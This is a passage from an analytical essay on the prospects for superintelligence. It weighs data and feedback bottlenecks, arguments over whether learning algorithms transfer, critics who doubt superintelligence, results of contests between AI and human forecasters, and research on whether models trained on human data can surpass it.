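Reed claims that models become good at what they practise. Their skills improve very unevenly, though one would expect them to improve together if a single general ability lay behind them all. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models and describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer on one observed failure. He sees no reason why automating AI research would make this piecemeal work unnecessary.

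He then argues that developers lack the material for most kinds of practice. Programmers leave behind the work itself as text, and public repositories hold enormous amounts of it, but most other workers leave only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. In his example, models have read plenty of strategy advice for the card game Dominion and can write more, but training has rewarded them for advice that looks good, not for strategies that win.

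Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data when training AI to program. He thinks most occupations now lack a comparable source of data. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help where there are no records at all, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as many examples still needs some.

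The phrase "no records at all" is too strong for many jobs. Court transcripts record part of what lawyers do, and a trainee who had read every negotiator's memoirs would have some advantage over one who hadn't. Reed admits that his claim about the data that companies hold is partly a guess. The gap he describes is still real, because a transcript leaves out the arguments a lawyer considered and dropped.

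### A product that nobody has bought

Reed doubts that developers could simulate the missing practice. The first reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Suppose an AI has to design a folding bicycle helmet. Nobody has bought one yet, so the developers build a panel of simulated customers from old product reviews to score each design out of ten. The first improvements raise the score from 4 to 7 by removing faults that any buyer would dislike, such as a strap that pinches. The AI then tries another hundred thousand designs and reaches 9.8, mostly by finding details that the panel overrates. Real cyclists may like this helmet no better than the one that scored 7, but the developers can't tell because the panel is their only source of feedback.

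Reed calls the same process on a larger scale a "Goodhart Singularity." In this scenario, an isolated AI improves itself against tests and seems to approach superintelligence, but the gains don't carry over to the real world. His example is software, where human maintainers would reject many of the changes that automatic graders accept.

A more accurate panel would reduce the helmet problem. But Reed also makes an argument he considers more speculative, that even a very good simulation would miss some of the information because it doesn't exist until people act. He attributes this argument to the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier. Commuters have never had to decide whether this helmet is worth £90 or whether they would carry it around an office. Some will decide only after a colleague buys one, and a rival may cut its prices in response.

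This limits what anyone can know in advance, but buyers' past behaviour is still some guide to what they will do. Human designers don't know the result in advance either, so an AI could be wrong about many products and still be better than every human designer. Hayek's point matters more when the goal is to become good at launching products in general, because that takes many launches with known results, and a data centre has none of its own.

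### Weak signals and slow experiments

Real-world use supplies feedback, but the feedback is often poor. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in 2025 that most environments are too complex relative to the signal they give for improvement. AlphaGo far surpassed people because Go was its entire environment. A model that acts in many real systems needs a different set of actions for each one, and the systems keep changing, so some of its training only preserves the skill it already has. Lambert expected reinforcement learning in new fields to look like robotics, which he called "a slow grind".

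He also saw no sign then that language models were on a path like AlphaGo's. Progress in mathematics has since made that judgement out of date, but it fits his explanation, because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is right, much as the rules of Go determine who won. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, and he thinks it is reasonable to expect much pretraining research to be automated within two or three years. He still doubts that models will gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

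Lambert's argument is also a problem for Reed's view. If an AI manages a shop, changes its prices and sells 3% more that week, the weather may have been the cause. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, point out that search engines deliberately shuffle their top results, so an agent that does the same thing twice can get different outcomes. Deployment gives a system real problems, but it may learn little from each one.

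Claims about the physical world raise a separate difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues call the "embodied bottleneck". An AI may propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the experiments do. Suppose it designs a thousand batteries in an afternoon, and each must survive 1,000 charges at four a day. A laboratory with enough equipment could test them all at once, but the results would still take 250 days, as would those for the next generation of designs.

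Genewein and colleagues say that how much this matters depends on whether superintelligence requires new concepts drawn from raw observation, as the abstraction barrier would imply. If it does, intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science. That would slow AI progress in a closed data centre, but it is not an argument for deploying AI throughout the economy, because a company could get its battery results from a private laboratory without having any customers.

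### Patel's change of mind

Reed credits Dwarkesh Patel with an earlier version of his view. In June 2025, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that models were hard to employ because they didn't improve with practice. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil make one attempt, then sending the pupil away and writing notes for the next. He thought that once models could learn on the job, there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one AI would do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job in the world. That system might become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms.

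Reed says Patel writes of the "necessity" of such an explosion, but in the June 2025 essay Patel describes it as something that could happen even if AI never sped up its own research. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt noted that the explosion might be slower if learning from few examples took a lot of computing power.

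In November 2026 Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence from at least "the better part of a decade" to 2030 at the latest. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes the change to AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, especially mathematics, and to what that progress implies for AI research. He expects skill at well-defined problems to matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe works, while mathematicians want to understand why a result is true.

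Patel doesn't seem to have changed his argument about deployment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that poor learning makes models less productive, and that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, he says, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now expects automated research to fix this within about a year, so the copies would no longer have to spread through the economy first.

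### Do learning algorithms transfer?

That expectation depends on whether researchers can develop a good learner without access to most of the work it will do. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) gives the most detailed case that they can. Forethought accepts that trained networks transfer badly. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go. But the algorithm that trained it can also learn Go, as AlphaZero showed. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and the control of robots. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna but can also do string theory.

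Automated researchers could therefore design a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre. On release, it would know little about most jobs, but it could learn a new one from no more data than a person needs. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a Transformer news article, reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the necessary breakthrough will probably come quickly, since humans show that such learning is possible. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, also takes the possibility seriously. According to the introduction to an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that people might have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

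Most of Forethought's examples only partly support the argument, because they show algorithms working in new fields but not learning them from little data. AlphaZero learned each game through millions of practice games, and Transformers need large datasets for images as well as for text. Only the human example shows quick learning across very different fields, and it makes people look somewhat more adaptable than they are, because people designed modern jobs for other people to learn.

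Still, evolution produced this ability without selecting for skill at string theory or accountancy, whereas developers can try to improve transfer between tasks and measure the results. Forethought suggests developing a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a complicated government IT system. Researchers would add a few real-world tasks and repeat the process until they found a method that transferred well.

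Reed had anticipated this kind of reply. He doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on, which he says evolution had. Patel thinks good enough measures already exist: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

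Goodhart's law applies to these measures as well. If researchers try 1,000 algorithms on the same unfamiliar games, and a poor algorithm has a 1% chance of doing well by luck, about ten poor ones would pass. New games would expose most of them, and developers can find or make many digital tasks, so Reed's claim that they would have nothing adequate to test on looks too strong. His doubt is more convincing for work where results arrive months later or where people react to what the system does. An algorithm that learns quickly on tasks a computer can score immediately could still learn slowly how to run a restaurant.

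The two sides also draw different lessons from the history of language models. Reed, like Forethought, suspects that much of the progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. Patel reports a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared data collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and likewise found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. But AI researchers made most of the improvement in data through better filtering and machine-written text, without being experts in other fields. The importance of data is therefore weaker evidence that developers need the rest of the economy. However, the study concerns models' ability to predict text, which is not the ability Reed says they lack.

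### How long the data would take to collect

Even Forethought's ideal learner would need data from real jobs, so Forethought and Reed disagree partly about how long learning would take. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience within four months. Reed mentions a similar plan, in which an AI company builds factories and pays workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he expects it to be slow and very expensive. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

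Automating work in this way is not the same as superintelligence. The human-quality ceiling limits what a system can learn from recordings of people's work, so it would still need its own experience. Four months of video also can't show whether a new factory was in the right place. In Drexler's terms, the system might finish training in the data centre with a superhuman capacity to learn but take much longer to acquire superhuman competence.

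Companies may also refuse to share their data, because it often protects them from competitors. Forethought gives an example with three firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would be $5, but the third firm would take $4 of that, because everyone would need the data it had kept. Each firm therefore has a reason not to sell. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is and expects most firms to accept some arrangement, such as training an AI on a firm's data and letting only that firm use it. Reed thinks organisations with such data have more bargaining power than they realise. He adds that AI companies might do best to enter industries themselves, one at a time, and own the businesses that produce the data.

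### Evidence that would favour each side

If Reed is right, AI will improve greatly in a field only after developers have access to real work there, and scores on internal tests will often rise without customers noticing much difference. The timing alone would be weak evidence, since companies tend to train models for a field at about the time they start selling to it. Stronger evidence would be a learning method that beat its rivals on hundreds of new digital tasks but did no better than them in hospitals or shops.

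The opposite result would most support Forethought's view. Researchers could take a method developed only on code, mathematics and games, give it an unfamiliar job such as scheduling a hospital's operating theatres, and compare its progress with a new employee's. If it learned as quickly as the employee, and then did the same in several other jobs that outsiders had picked after the method was finished, that would seriously weaken Reed's argument. Current models' failure to edit Patel's videos doesn't settle the question, because Forethought already accepts that trained networks transfer badly.

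Ding and Wang propose a more direct comparison between real and artificial experience. They predict that systems trained in commercial supply networks, where a payment or a delivery can confirm each result, will need fewer examples and discover more new concepts than systems trained in simulations or on their own output. They also say which results would make them retract the claim. Both work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces and would benefit if they were right, so it would be better for someone else to run the experiment.

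## The view that superintelligence is a confused idea or would gain little

People who reject the idea of superintelligence usually make one or more of three claims: that intelligence is not a quantity anyone could raise far above the human level, that more of it would gain little because chance and missing information limit what it can achieve, and that nobody knows how to build such a system. The claims are independent. For example, intelligence could be a sound concept and still help little in predicting a close election.

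### Brains, tools and institutions

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued against the concept in a well-known 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that a mind is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot raise intelligence indefinitely. He compared this to a factory, where speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't by itself increase output.

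Chollet argued mostly from human examples. Someone born 10,000 years ago with great potential would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. People with exceptional IQs today don't have exceptional power over the world, and they leave most major problems unsolved. On his account, most human intelligence is in books, computers and scientific institutions, and individual brains were never the main limit on it.

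Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They are more concerned with power, the ability to change one's environment, than with intelligence. People have gained enormous power through technology while their brains have hardly changed, and AI is another technology they can use. They conclude that comparing a machine with an unaided person is misleading. This is a fair criticism of Good's definition, which makes that comparison. It applies less to DeepMind's threshold, which compares the machine with a huge organisation of experts using 2010 technology.

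One reply is that tools also come from thinking. People had to invent writing, calculus and the transistor, and a chimpanzee with a library and a laboratory would not become a chemist. Eliezer Yudkowsky repeatedly compares people with chimpanzees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chimpanzees also have bodies and environments, so if Chollet's argument worked, it would seem to prove that people couldn't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky adds that the careers of gifted people are a poor guide to what a machine could do, because human brains are so alike that even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

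Yudkowsky's other main example is Go. Human players depend on a culture of recorded games and expert teachers that no individual could fully reinvent, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with chimpanzees, because reinventing chemistry, unlike reinventing Go, would require measurements. But an AI would start with the books, software and instruments that people already have, so it wouldn't need to reinvent chemistry, and Chollet's prehistoric genius is a poor comparison too.

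Institutions don't always outperform individuals. Garry Kasparov once played a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players, and he won. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech is slow. But Kasparov had learned a great deal from other people's games, so he also had the help of civilisation.

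Both writers accept that when one part of a system improves, other parts can hold it back, but they disagree about how much. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster because they would still have to wait for experiments, but that would still be a large speedup.

### Comparing minds without a single scale

Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, partly on the basis of the "no free lunch" theorem. Yudkowsky's answer includes an example that shows how one learner can be more general than another without being best at everything. In slightly simplified form, three programs watch a series of coin flips and predict the next one:

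- **The fixed program** always gives heads a 73% chance.
- **The counting program** uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%.
- **The pattern program** does the same but also looks for repeated sequences.

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed program predicts slightly better at first, but the counting program nearly catches up within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin has a very different bias, the counting program soon does much better. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, the counting program settles on a one-third chance of heads, while the pattern program can predict almost every flip. The pattern program never does much worse than the others and sometimes does much better, so it is reasonable to call it more general.

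If an AI system proved harder theorems, designed better catalysts and wrote more reliable software than the best people in each field, it would be ahead of them in those fields however the results were weighted. If each side won at some tasks, an overall verdict would depend on how much weight each task got, as the Legg–Hutter score does. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any single number for machine intelligence, but a system could still be far better than people at nearly every task on a long list.

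### Where chance sets the limit

Even a superintelligence could not predict the toss of a fair coin. Many of the things governments and companies most want to know may also be partly unpredictable, because they depend on small accidents or on facts that nobody has recorded. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple software.

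The Brier score, on which lower is better, illustrates such a limit. For a yes-or-no question, it adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98 if it doesn't. The expected score is (0.7 × 0.18) + (0.3 × 0.98) = 0.42.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
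|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

No forecast can average better than 0.42, so a perfect forecaster would beat someone who says 60% by only 0.02. If most important questions were like this one, and experts were already within a few points of the true probability, extra intelligence would hardly improve forecasts.

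But a 70% chance often depends on how much the forecaster knows. Suppose a newspaper reader gives each of 100 court cases a 70% chance of success. A better analyst studies the judges' earlier rulings and can separate the cases into 60 with a 90% chance and 40 with a 40% chance. The average is still 70%, and for both forecasters, events happen as often as predicted. Yet the analyst has a better expected score, 0.30 compared with the newspaper reader's 0.42, because what looked like pure chance was partly a lack of information or skill.

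The limit therefore differs from field to field and has to be measured in each. Chance doesn't determine whether a theorem is true, so this argument hardly applies to mathematics. It applies much more to politics, where Sotala found that the accuracy of forecasts approaches chance three to five years ahead.

### AI against the best forecasters

The prediction website Metaculus runs a contest, FutureEval, that is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI programs, or "bots", answer questions about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer some of the same questions. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions.

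For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probabilities each team gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −13.4. Zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
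|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 65.5% to an event that the professionals gave 80%, and the event then happened. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 79.8%. The bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year, and luck could easily explain the remaining difference. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as this summer's would appear about 94% of the time.

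The best individual people were still ahead of the best bots. Wilson reports that professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that on August 20 a bot called laertes led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political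 questions, but now thinks they are close. However, when many bots enter a contest, one may win partly by luck, so FutureEval's comparison of teams is better evidence.

A third test, ForecastBench, is harder to interpret. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. But the superforecasters last answered the test's questions in 2024, and the institute used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

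*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison. It points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 test worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It also suggests that AI systems may mostly copy market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI's estimate fell below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is very little evidence.

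Copying would matter a great deal, because a system that only repeats the crowd's forecast can never beat the crowd. FutureEval's human baseline isn't outdated, since people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's professionals as still leading "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results no longer support that.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far against a team of trained people. The best bots have matched the team but not clearly beaten it. Scores have barely changed since the spring, but two seasons cannot show whether the bots have reached a limit, because the bots and the team were already so close by then.

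### How much room is left above people?

A tie with the best people doesn't show that nobody could do better. In the court case example, two newspaper readers who both said 70% would tie at 0.42, and their scores wouldn't show that the analyst could reach 0.30. Professionals and bots read much of the same news and may miss the same things. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that superforecasters are only a reference point and that AI may surpass them.

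Top forecasters already seem to have room for improvement on some subjects. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Todd found that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Better forecasters could presumably have noticed the pattern.

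The contests also haven't covered the kinds of question for which advice would be most valuable. One kind is the conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if something else happens first, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Most contest questions are settled within months, so the results are little evidence about predictions years ahead, where the case for a limit is much stronger.

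Researchers could measure the limit directly in a world they can restart. The institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load the same saved game many times and count the results, or change one thing and see the effect. If war broke out in 70 of 100 replays, they would know the chance was about 70% and could see how far off each forecaster was. The institute chose the game to study cause and effect, but the same method could show how much better than the best people a forecaster could be. The answer for a game might not hold for real politics.

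Even a small advantage in forecasting can bring large gains in money or power to someone who can use it repeatedly. Suppose an investor can make even-money bets on events that have a 52% chance of happening but that everyone else puts at 50%. The investor's expected Brier score is 0.4992, against 0.5 for everyone else, a difference too small to notice in a forecasting contest. Yet each £1 bet earns 4p on average, so a million of them would earn about £40,000. In practice, other investors would eventually notice and the odds would change.

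Forecasting is also just one way to deal with an uncertain future. A farmer who can't predict rain can install irrigation, and a company that doesn't know what customers want can run a trial. A more capable system might get most of its advantage by finding easy ways to collect missing information or to make the uncertainty matter less.

### No known method

The third claim is that engineers don't know how to build superintelligent machines. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks AI companies cannot deliver what they promise. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He believes that many important innovations are missing and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He sees the claim that models will invent the rest themselves as a way to discuss science fiction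 without engaging with technical details.

He has a point about the missing details. Engineers can show how a proposed bridge will stand up, but nobody can show how a superintelligence would work. Even Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect seriously, admit large gaps in all four routes they describe. These gaps are a good reason to be wary of anyone who confidently predicts when it will be built.

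However, not knowing a method is evidence that none exists only if people have searched so thoroughly that they would probably have found one. Newport writes only that we don't know whether superintelligence is possible, which is a much weaker claim than calling it a fairy tale. He also points out that AI is more than language models, and that systems for playing games, predicting protein structures and driving cars were built mostly without them. If so, the limits of language models wouldn't rule out other approaches.

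AI has also begun to find methods that no person knew. Until AI produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, nobody could have described how to do it. This doesn't show that AI could work out how to build a superintelligence, since success at that is much harder to check than success in mathematics. But it does mean that people's not knowing every step of the companies' plan is not enough reason to dismiss it.

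Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, cites hardware limits to challenge expectations of both AGI and superintelligence in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He complains that people treat superintelligence as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical" (reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), one of the constraints he has in mind is the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by moving data between a computer's memory and its processor.

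Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip can read 5 trillion bytes a second from its memory. The chip needs a fiftieth of a second to read the whole model, which it must do for every token, so it cannot write more than 50 tokens a second for one user, however fast it does arithmetic. If it works on 64 users' requests together, each reading of the model serves all of them, and the total rises to as many as 3,200 tokens a second. The limit for each user stays the same unless developers make the model smaller, divide it among several chips or find a way to produce several tokens per reading.

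Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the computing company Together AI, argues that developers greatly underuse current chips, and that designing software and hardware together could make them about ten times as effective, according to the company's *Research POV* (2025). Together AI sells computing power, so it has an interest in this being true. A tenfold gain would also only delay reaching a physical limit.

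Dettmers's argument is stronger against superintelligence than against AGI. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible, though it could be too expensive to build with the kinds of chip we know how to make. We have no such example of superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computing power it would need.

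## Can training produce abilities that human data does not contain?

However many chips its developers have, a model trained on people's work can become superhuman only if training takes it beyond what those people can do. Forethought expects progress to slow at the limit of human ability, and Silver and Sutton think imitation alone cannot get past it. Researchers have tested whether training can get past it using mostly small models, where they can control what goes into the training.

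### Imitators that beat their teachers

A model trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data contained only games by players up to a certain rating, with the moves given as plain text and without the board or the rules.

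| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its best players |

Weak players make different mistakes from one another, which helped the first two models. Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A model that chooses moves in those proportions plays no better than they do. But developers can lower its temperature, a setting that shifts its choices towards the most probable options. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's share rises from 40% to 73%. Close to zero, the model always plays the best move, which is also the move that would win a vote among the players.

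A vote fails when too many people share an error. If half the players fall for the same trap and only 30% see through it, the low-temperature model falls for it every time and plays the position worse than its teachers do on average. Similarly, nearly everyone who wrote about physics in 1700 assumed that time passes at the same rate for all observers, so no vote among them would have produced relativity. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of variety explains the third model's result. A player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a slip-prone player rated 2000. They say their result shows only that a model can remove errors, and is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

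*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways for an imitator to surpass the people it imitates. It can learn each subject from the specialists who write about it, and so have expertise in more subjects than any one of them. It can also combine what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Together these might produce a system better than any individual, which is roughly what Good had in mind. DeepMind's threshold is harder to reach this way, because an organisation of tens of thousands of experts also combines its members' knowledge. The taxonomy does not cover the discovery of skills that no teacher has.

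### When the human text runs out

Imitation also depends on the supply of human data. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its recent model, some of them images, equal about 15% of the central estimate. If the text ran out, developers could no longer improve models by adding more of the same kind, though the models would not get worse.

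Machine-written text is the obvious substitute for human writing, but careless use of it can damage the models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new collection, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The result, which they called model collapse, was that rare material disappeared first and later models produced repetitive nonsense.

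The first losses come from chance in sampling. Suppose one training sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences cannot learn the fact or pass it on.

Keeping the human text in the training data prevents model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models stayed stable when each generation's text was added to the old collection instead of replacing it. In a simplified case with an exact solution, replacing the data made the error ten times as large after ten generations, while accumulating it kept the error below about 1.65 times the original, however many generations followed. Avoiding collapse does not by itself improve a model, however,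 and a model's unchecked output adds no information about the world.

### Models that have read only old books

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that language models lack abduction, the kind of reasoning that proposes a new explanation. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes it from deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases. His example is general relativity. Einstein had little data to generalise from, and he could not deduce his axioms because they were the premises. Zahavy accepts that a model might do the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions, but calls it "structurally incapable" of arriving at them itself.

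An ordinary model cannot show whether training could produce a discovery like Einstein's, because its training data already describes his work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two proposals reinterpreted existing results, as Einstein did with Lorentz's work. The model was right 87% of the time when the historical episodes carried their usual names, but 48% of the time when the researchers disguised them, which is no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time because it could recognise the formula. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work either.

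Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed ending the training data at 1911 to see whether a model could rediscover general relativity. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026) summarises a *Nature* report on the first attempts at such tests in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"). Michael Hla, an independent researcher, took a model trained on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena that people could already observe at the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers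 failed.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The researchers tested whether it could learn to write programs in Python, a language created decades after its cutoff, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, it sometimes could, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

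Models trained on old text are hard to keep free of later knowledge, so one that comes close to a later discovery could be repeating something from its training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 printed "Digitized by Google". An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some knowledge of the United Nations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla trained a separate, stricter version because the standard base model had been trained on some data from after 1900.

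The failures are weak evidence too, because all these models are poor at science in general and would not be expected to invent relativity. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing earns about 25%. Hla's pre-1900 base model scored 36.7%, talkie 55.8%, and a modern model with only 4 billion parameters 77.4%. Some of the gap comes from poor transcription of old books. Levine and colleagues found that raw machine transcriptions taught a model only 30% as efficiently as transcriptions by people. They think more than a trillion tokens of historical text may be available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Testing a model that capable would be more informative.

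*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could arrive at the concept of zero on their own while doing arithmetic. None could, with or without earlier training on language. The models improved a great deal after tens or hundreds of examples involving zero, and those already trained on language needed about half as many examples as the others.

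### New facts and unknown laws

Discovery looks more feasible when it means completing a pattern. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made some discoveries, and they made more when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

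Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be new. If 2,000 of the 10,000 statements in a collection appear exactly once, the chance that the next true statement will be new is about 20%. A model that has learned the proportions well should therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen, some of which are discoveries and others falsehoods.

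Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that a limited set of unseen statements, which they call the frontier, is plausible but unsettled given the training data. Ignoring errors from imperfect learning and limited samples, the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries, *D*, lies in the range

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

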